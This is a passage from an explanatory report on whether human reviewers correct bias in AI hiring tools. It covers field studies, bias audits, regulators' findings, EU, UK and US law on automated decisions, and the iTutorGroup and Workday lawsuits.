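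The AI's own picks offer a rough check on whether the vacancies themselves differed, because recruiters had no influence on those picks. They scored 0.699 overall and 0.710 where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 where recruiters ignored it. The AI's picks were therefore about 0.03 closer to parity in the vacancies where recruiters chose to use them. The recruiters' final contacts differ by 0.041 between the two kinds of vacancy, and most of that could come from the vacancies themselves. (The paper gives this difference as 0.063, but that is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.) Differences between vacancies can't explain the rise from 0.710 to 0.791, since both scores come from the same vacancies.

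The search results have hidden names and photos since September 2021, and also omit gender and date of birth. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, though they would have had to guess candidates' gender from their careers or from details in the full CV. Or the recruiters may simply have judged relevance better than the AI did, which would have benefited women it had underrated. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show what recruiters would do if the search results displayed names and photos. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned its preference for men from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

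Parity may not be the right target either. The study uses a conditional measure of fairness, but in the main analysis the only condition is that the CV was online. If employers had posted more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, men would have a higher contact rate even if recruiters were perfectly fair. A second analysis partly corrects for differences in demand by comparing women and men within 87 job categories. Men had the higher contact rate in 85% of them. The score was 0.37 in telecommunications and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, but 1.39 in executive management and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Kaya and Bogers did not split these scores by method, so how much the AI contributed to them is unknown.

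Results were fairer among candidates who received more attention. In vacancies where recruiters ignored the list, the score was 0.687 for the people whose entries they saw, 0.693 for those they clicked on and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that deliberation reduces bias. The score could also rise because the first group contains whatever the search engine returned, and recruiters then discard irrelevant results.

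Individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation between vacancies. More balanced lists drew slightly more positive replies from candidates, although the correlation was negligible (0.067), so there is no sign that balance made the lists worse. But these replies don't measure employers' interest. Jobindex does not know who was hired, and an employer that interviewed mostly men could have undone all the recruiters' corrections.

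### Overrides and hires

Studies that follow applicants further through the hiring process differ on what people add. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis of meta-algorithmic judgments, their term for the judgments people make about an algorithm's output, at a large Swedish employer with many sites. According to Bommasani and colleagues, human judgments informed by algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory in that study than human judgments alone, the opposite of what Kaya and Bogers report. The Jobindex recruiters chose whom to contact for someone else's vacancy, from search results without names, while the Swedish study covers hiring at the employer itself. That might explain the difference, but one company and one job portal are too few to tell.

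For *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers override its recommendations. Managers with more overrides made worse hires on average, judged by how long the new workers stayed. In a field experiment on white-collar jobs, Bo Cowgill found that a screening algorithm selected good candidates with unusual backgrounds whom people tended to pass over.

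Both studies suggest that reviewers often override good advice for bad reasons. Neither tested whether overrides correct a tool that is biased by age, sex or origin. A manager who is a poor judge of which hires will stay can still notice that a score is unfair to women. A decisive trial would have some reviewers use a deliberately biased agent to screen real applicants, which no employer could ethically do.

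### Managers who do not look

The Danish recruiters searched for more candidates, but managers at many British employers seem to consider fewer. Most of the employers who spoke to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for its 2026 follow-up described their tools as support for human decisions, because a manager saw the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO frequently saw evidence that these managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications.

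The number of applications explains much of this. In an example from the ICO, a company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each for two minutes would take over 330 hours. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

Only a few of the employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The ICO found that many applicants went without a real review, but it did not examine outcomes, so its findings do not show that any particular group was harmed as a result. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and they committed to acting on its recommendations.

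### Where experiments and observation disagree

In the simulated task by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed severely biased advice in 85% to 91% of cases. The Danish recruiters were far less compliant, ignoring the AI's list completely in 37% of vacancies and still finding most of their candidates elsewhere when they used it. Their review also moved the list towards parity, whereas the European professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gave a discriminatory AI and a fair one the same small weight.

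Participants in the experiments saw every candidate, but reviewers at work choose which applications to look at. Experiments can therefore overstate how closely recruiters follow an AI if the recruiters are free to search on their own. They can also overstate how much managers correct it if the managers never open low-scoring applications.

Observational studies can also track reviewers over months of use. Over the 27 months, scores rose for vacancies where recruiters used the list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top picks also moved towards parity, although Jobindex never retrained the model. A change in who had a CV online could explain both trends.

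Experiments still give better evidence about causes. Wilson and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so they know that it changed people's choices, whereas Kaya and Bogers have to infer how the AI's list affected recruiters who chose to read it. Their Danish study also covers only gender. For origin, they cite a 2021 study by Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler of a recruitment platform where recruiters sent 4% to 19% fewer contact messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds. Adding a human search to an AI's list could therefore help women but do little for the payroll applicant from Kraków.

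### Filters and guesses inside commercial tools

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on audits of companies that develop or provide such tools, whose products researchers rarely get to see. The audits took place between August 2023 and May 2024 with the companies' consent. Some products had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, without any clever wording. Vendors now promise to block this kind of direct filtering.

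Several providers also guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone, and did not always tell the candidates. They mostly used the guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO considered the guesses too inaccurate for that purpose, since they worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". Polish and English applicants would both count as white, so such a check would miss a tool that marked down Polish applicants.

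One provider built a large database from public networking profiles and data vendors, and guessed each person's gender and ethnicity from their name and profile. It let recruiters use these guesses to filter groups in or out of the list of suggested candidates. An outside organisation ran the provider's only bias test, using artificial data. Some sourcing tools offered such guesses to help employers find a more diverse workforce, but recruiters can also use such filters to remove women from a list.

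The same provider relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but it had not told them so or given them a way to do it. Some other companies did better by reviewing the grades that recruiters had changed and looking for patterns, which let them use individual overrides to test the tool.

The regulator made 296 recommendations. The providers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, so they have probably removed some of these features. The audits did not cover generative AI, so they provide little evidence about agents built on language models.

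Talenteria, one of the two platforms that Privacy International tested in early 2026, uses ChatGPT for some of its work. Both platforms gave inconsistent scores, which matters for reviewers as well as applicants because a recruiter normally sees only one score per candidate and cannot know that the same CV might have scored quite differently on another submission. Neither platform explained much about how it scored CVs, and both showed the algorithm's assessment by default.

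The platforms' tendency to rank generic CVs written by ChatGPT above better ones is also a problem for human reviewers. A reviewer would immediately notice the missing employers and universities, but might never read the better CV if they work down a ranked list.

### Racial gaps that disappear in the average

The largest study of a commercial screening tool in use, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

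Applicants to pymetrics's clients play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The model's input includes no name, photo or list of languages, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use.

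Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably within the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics's own researchers had reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, explains the difference with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

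| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 |

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. They counted a position only if its impact ratio was below 0.8, the gap was statistically significant and at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They also corrected for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so complete reversals like the one in the table were rare. The average probably didn't show the large gaps because most other positions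 had small ones.

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI's summary gives these as shares of applicants, but in the paper, 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. About 41,000 more applications to these positions would have gone forward if those from Black and Asian people had been recommended at the same rate as those from the most favoured group. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

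This is strong evidence that a tool can produce racial gaps without any obvious proxies from a résumé. It doesn't show that the gaps were unlawful, since the researchers could not measure how well the games predict performance at work. It also doesn't show what reviewers did. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection because each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many to read. Where there are fewer applications, reviewers may shortlist some low-ranked candidates. The paper cites a 2026 study by Fabris and colleagues in which applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

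### The same people rejected again and again

When several employers buy from one vendor, their decisions are no longer separate chances for the applicant. If each position decided independently, the probability of being rejected by all of them would be the individual rejection rates multiplied together:

P(rejected by all k positions) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and less than 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The observed shares were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rate and also found more repeated rejection than independence would produce, whatever the number of applications.

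Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them if the person applies again, so a poor result can count against someone for most of a year. Different employers also sometimes used the same model, though few people applied to more than one employer that shared a model.

The researchers compared their results with a field experiment on large US companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because those jobs were all entry-level and the researchers had to decide which fictitious résumés counted as the same person, but it suggests that the clustering comes from the shared vendor and is not a general feature of hiring.

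The team also had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 models. Each applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models. But if people applied only to positions similar to those they had actually chosen, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Some of the people repeatedly rejected may have been poor candidates, which the study cannot check. A reviewer at a single employer would struggle to notice the problem because she sees one low score and not the other nine. But if she read the application itself, she would give the candidate a partly independent second chance. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies can also reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model. That could apply to hiring agents built on the same few language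 models, although the study did not test any.

### New York City's published audits

New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent over a year searching for these summaries and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require results by age, so 16 months of audits do not show whether the tools disadvantage older applicants.

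In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

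Employers do not have to reach any particular ratio, and the published ratios are less certain than they appear. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.8, and leaves out 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would lie between:

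40 / (100 + 50) = 27% and (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 60%

The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

The audits often used data from outside the company that published them. Auditors may combine records from several employers, so a company's audit can include few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of these were meaningless as evidence. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool had screened for. This matters because pooling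 data can make gaps disappear, as it did in the pymetrics results.

The audits also cover only the tool's output. For tools that give scores, they report how many people in each group scored above the median, although an employer may advance only the top tenth. They do not record whom a reviewer then accepted or rejected, so even a perfect set of audits could not show whether reviewers correct the tool.

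It is hard to establish how many employers comply. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The companies without audits are not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not recruit in the city and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. A missing audit may mean that the employer violated the law or that it concluded the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 25 reports Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024.

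The latest official review, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state auditors' findings for the two years to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

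## What laws require of the person who decides

Whether a hiring tool needs a bias audit in New York depends on how much a person relies on its score, and employers largely decide for themselves whether they need one. Several data protection and AI laws also tie an employer's duties to a person's role in the decision. Under discrimination law, however, an employer that unlawfully rejects women is liable whether a manager or an AI agent chose to reject them.

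### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the article in 2017 as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they never object. The European Commission later tried to change that interpretation.

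An employer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because someone who needs the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more useful, since the authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones. An employer that relies on consent or contract must let the applicant obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses data on ethnic origin.

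The employer must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-203/22, that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer. If the payroll applicant from Kraków had applied in Lyon and an agent had rejected her, she could have asked how the agent used her languages and dates.

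An applicant has much less legal protection if a person made the decision. The guidelines say that a token review isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but they don't say how much a score may influence a reviewer who does consider the application.

### A ranked shortlist after SCHUFA

The Court of Justice dealt with part of that question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only a general outline and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled (C-634/21) that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. Without this ruling, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, even though the lender was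 unable to explain it.

Whether a ranked shortlist counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how the employer uses it. In the earlier payroll example, 300 people applied, the agent shortlisted 78 and a reviewer invited 26. Nobody read the other 222 applications, so the agent alone rejected them, and Article 22 very probably applies. If the reviewer read all 78 shortlisted files and turned down 52 on her own assessment, she made those decisions herself. If she invited the 26 with the highest scores, she drew strongly on the ranking, and the other 52 may also have a claim.

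In hiring, unlike in lending, the vendor that produces the score usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. The employer therefore remains responsible for the score and can't send applicants to the vendor for an explanation. A vendor that scores people from its own database and sells the results to many employers is closer to the position of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau.

Scholars differ on how far the ruling goes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read it to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to change it, as long as the earlier automated step was decisive. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, emphasize the reviewer's authority and competence to change the outcome. Wilson's participants could choose freely but mostly followed severely biased advice. Choices like theirs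 might count as automated under Laux and Ruschemeier's reading but would probably pass a test of authority and competence. An employer can prove authority with a job description, but to show that the score was not decisive, it would need records of how often reviewers departed from the score.

### What the EU AI Act expects of a reviewer

Under the GDPR, a human decision can take an employer outside a rule. The EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, which include those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the vendor, to build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

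- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per application or a number of rejected files that someone must open.

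These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. Until then, EU applicants rely mainly on Article 22 and discrimination law.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They find it odd that only the vendor has an express duty concerning this bias. The vendor designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer controls other causes, such as how many applications a reviewer must clear in a day, how tired she is and whether anyone holds her to account. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty as far as they control the causes, which they consider a plausible but not certain reading of Article 26. Corrêa and colleagues add that vendors choose the oversight measures without knowing where customers will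 use the system, and that the Act doesn't require vendors and customers to cooperate before first use.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it insufficient for a vendor to add a sentence about automation bias to the manual, as they expect some to do. The European Commission's experiment supports them, because its warning about discrimination made no difference to how often professionals followed the AI.

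Too much suspicion of the agent can also harm applicants, for example if a reviewer overrides it and rejects a strong older candidate whom it had ranked fairly. The Act mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, so a cautious vendor may design its product to encourage overrides.

Article 6(3) also exempts some systems from the high-risk category, including ones not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a person can still sway that person's decision. The exemption is narrower for hiring agents than they suggest, because the same article keeps any system that profiles people in the high-risk category, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

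### Tests of human involvement compared

Other laws draw the line elsewhere.

| Law | When a person's role takes the tool out of scope | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person really weighs the case and the score is not decisive | 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | There is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | February 2026 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score is not the only, heaviest or overriding factor | Enforced since July 2023 |
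| California privacy rules | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The tool does not "materially influence" the decision | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Never for this reason alone, since oversight is itself a duty | December 2027 |

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's implementing rules narrowed this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to override conclusions reached in another way. If an employer weighs an agent's score at 34% and experience and a written test at 33% each, the tool needs a bias audit. Shifting one percentage point from the score to experience would remove that requirement,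 although the shortlist would hardly change. Few employers assign such exact weights, so most can describe the score as one factor among several.

A New York employer isn't exempt just because a person makes the final hiring decision, since the law also applies to screening. If an agent automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70, the employer is relying on the agent's output alone at that stage, whoever makes the job offer. But if a manager looks at the score beside each résumé and then clicks "reject", the employer can argue that other factors counted too.

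California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated those decisions. The final rules don't apply to a tool if a human reviewer meets the conditions in the table. Otherwise, the employer must notify applicants in advance, explain the decision on request and offer an opt-out. The employer can refuse the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with power to overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The state's employment regulations also cover tools that merely assist a person.

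Colorado's replacement law applies broadly and includes a right to human review. It can apply even when a person makes the decision, because a score can still materially influence that decision. An employer could argue that its recruiters barely look at the score, but paying for the score would make that argument harder to believe.

### The UK's test in practice

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the old rule largely prohibited solely automated decisions, but since 5 February 2026 employers may make them if they provide safeguards and a right to challenge the decision. Tighter limits still apply when a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as ethnic origin.

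The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the reviewer should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
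- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave the other candidates without review. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either, so a recruiter who carefully writes the brief has not taken part in each rejection. The ICO also tells employers to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which reviewers often find hard to explain or challenge.

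These safeguards, including human review, apply only if there is a decision. In the ICO's view, a yes-or-no knockout question doesn't produce one, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. That is reasonable for a question about the right to work in the UK. But an employer could also ask whether English is the applicant's first language. The software would then reject the woman from Kraków without any of these safeguards, leaving her with a claim for indirect discrimination.

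The guidance is not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. These will feed into a statutory code of practice. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents for the code, including on logging and on who is legally responsible for what an agent does with personal data.

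### How a nominal reviewer can remove protections

The ICO lets UK employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or automate decisions and apply the safeguards. Under the safeguards, an applicant rejected by an agent can learn that it rejected her, make her case and ask for a person to look again. If a reviewer properly reads her file instead, she has already had a human judgement.

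An applicant gets neither if the employer wrongly believes that its reviewer meets the legal standard. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO seem to have made this mistake, so they had not put the safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which makes the finding less serious, but a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to use them.

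Employers don't need to act in bad faith for this to happen. Reading every application takes hundreds of hours, and the safeguards cost money and invite complaints, while a manager can click through a list of low scores with almost no time or money. In New York, that cursory review can let an employer skip the bias audit, which is the only source of public figures on how the tool treats different groups. In California, it may let the employer avoid giving applicants notice and an opt-out, if nobody checks whether the reviewer analysed anything.

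Under the legal tests, the substance of the human review matters. A regulator with access to the employer's logs could see that a manager rejected 200 people in four minutes. Applicants can't see this, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a person really made a decision. The AI Act reduces the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, because doing so breaches a duty under the Act instead of avoiding one. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, even when a person made the decision based on its output. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an employer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, if its trained and well-informed reviewers just follow the score.

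### What a person can add

Some arguments for human decisions don't depend on reviewers being good at spotting bias. Corrêa and colleagues argue that software can't be held liable, so a person should stand behind each decision. They also value empathy, meaning attention to circumstances that a fixed standard leaves out. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student cares for siblings at home. In hiring, a career gap could call for the same attention. The ICO's older draft on recruitment, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, warns of software that eliminates people for gaps caused by serious illness. A reviewer who reads the covering letter can make allowance for the illness.

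Liability is a weaker reason to require a human reviewer in employment than in some other fields, because applicants sue the employer, which is liable with or without a reviewer. Naming a person can also misplace the blame. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers the last and weakest link in the chain, and worry that the Act burdens them but contains little about how the employer organises their work.

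A person can also hear an appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which an applicant can request after an automated decision. Hearing appeals takes far fewer hours than reading every application, because a person reviews only the cases of applicants who object.

How well this works depends on whether applicants can recognise a mistake. In one example from the ICO's draft, a financial firm has 20,000 graduate applicants and uses software that is 99.9% accurate to remove those who don't meet the minimum criteria. The ICO expects the software to wrongly eliminate about 20 suitable people. That is an upper limit, since some of the 20 errors could be unsuitable people who got through. The firm tells applicants what the software checks, so anyone who is rejected despite having the required degree knows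 that something went wrong. But a candidate who scores 69 for "fit" against a cut-off of 70 can't tell whether she lost two points because of her age, and she may not think of appealing.

### Whether anyone can prove automation bias

If a vendor or employer must guard against automation bias, a regulator needs to be able to show that it occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will often be possible. Legal cases usually concern one or a few decisions, while psychologists establish a bias from many decisions. Re-enacting a company's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. No standard test for automation bias exists, and the closest model, the implicit association test, is disputed as a predictor of behavior.

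Over-reliance means following wrong advice, but in hiring there is often no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker's work on how people detect errors in AI output. A vendor promises that its tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the vendor's standard. The reviewer may look at the candidates and find the result fair, and she isn't bound by the vendor's figure, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If she approves the list, it is unclear whether she has over-relied on the tool or exercised her own judgement.

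The numbers aren't enough to answer that question. Someone who drew seven of the 20 names from a hat would pick three or fewer women half the time. The same rates among thousands of applicants would be hard to explain by chance, but they would be evidence about the tool, not about what the reviewer was thinking.

Corrêa and colleagues are more hopeful, although they accept that people often miss errors even with training, time and authority. They cite the work of Langer, Baum and Schlicker as a way to find out what makes detection more reliable. Researchers can also measure how much a recommendation influences people without knowing who the best candidate is, as Wilson and colleagues did. This shows that people rely on the recommendation, but showing that they rely on it too much takes further argument, since following good advice is sensible.

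An employer could help test whether reviewers check the agent's work by planting applications that the agent has assessed with factual errors, such as marking a candidate as lacking a certificate that her résumé plainly lists. If reviewers miss most of these errors, they aren't reading the files, though the test can't settle whether two experienced payroll clerks deserve the same score. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to object to the cost. For now they see expert testimony as the only practical option. An expert could examine what the employer told its reviewers and check time stamps for signs that they had stopped paying attention. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards that will add detail to the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures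 can change as the evidence does.

### Dividing oversight between several people

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, avoid some of these difficulties by judging oversight on whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in law, psychology and computer science. Overseers must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention they can carry out in the time available.

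The framework assigns these tasks to people who see different information. In its hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower applicants' scores.

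- A hiring manager checks individual applicants. A warning tool shows her the sound quality and the transcription error rate, and she can ignore the score and assess the person herself.
- A technician follows results across groups on a dashboard and can stop the scoring model.
- Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. They too can stop the model and propose a remedy.

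The manager could help the woman from Kraków because a garbled transcript is visible in a single case. If a model gave Polish names two points less, no single file would show it, and the manager could do nothing about it. The technician might notice the pattern if the company holds data on applicants' origins, but most legal tests of human involvement concern the person who handles the individual decision.

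Filling in the template for this example also showed that two formally designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues see limited time as a further risk, because a manager with many applicants may not notice that the score is inadequate for some of them. They warn that poorly designed oversight can become symbolic and leave the overseer blamed for failures she could not have prevented. They worked through the hiring case on paper, as they did for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and have not tested whether an employer that adopts the framework wrongly rejects fewer people.

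## What court cases and enforcement have shown

Courts have decided very little about software that screens job applicants. The clearest case, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, ended in a settlement. The largest case, against the software vendor Workday, began in 2023 and has not reached trial, so nobody has proved or disproved the allegation that its tools disadvantage older applicants.

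### An age limit written into the software

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Claims Journal (2023) puts the number of people who shared in the settlement at more than 200.

One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. Legal Dive reports that she was immediately rejected when she used her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. This was in effect a paired-résumé audit with a single pair, which was enough to raise strong suspicion because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. A language model's score might have changed between the two submissions even if the date of birth had not.

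The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, and a federal judge approved the settlement in September 2023. The company agreed to pay $365,000, or less than $1,825 per person on average, and denied wrongdoing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, it had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it resumes hiring there while the settlement is in force, it may not ask for a date of birth before offering a job.

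The alleged rule also treated the sexes differently, since it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman but not a 57-year-old man. The lawsuit claimed only age discrimination, JD Supra notes, but the settlement also prohibits sex discrimination.

A case over an explicit age limit is the easiest kind to prove. Such a limit is disparate treatment, so the EEOC needed neither statistics on thousands of applicants nor an expert to interpret a model. There was also no reviewer who might have had other reasons for each rejection. The parties planned to argue first about whether the tutors were employees, because the age statute doesn't cover independent contractors. The EEOC's regional attorney maintained that they were, because the company closely controlled their work.

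The rule alleged in EEOC v. iTutorGroup only required software to compare an applicant's birth date with an age limit for each sex, though people often call it an AI case. If a hiring agent instead gives older applicants slightly lower scores, there is no such rule to find.

### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening tools and had been rejected each time. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he alleged that his graduation year could reveal his age and that his degree from a historically Black college could reveal his race.

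Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, because the employers that rejected him all used its software. But US employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show how Workday fitted any of these categories, but she allowed him to amend it.

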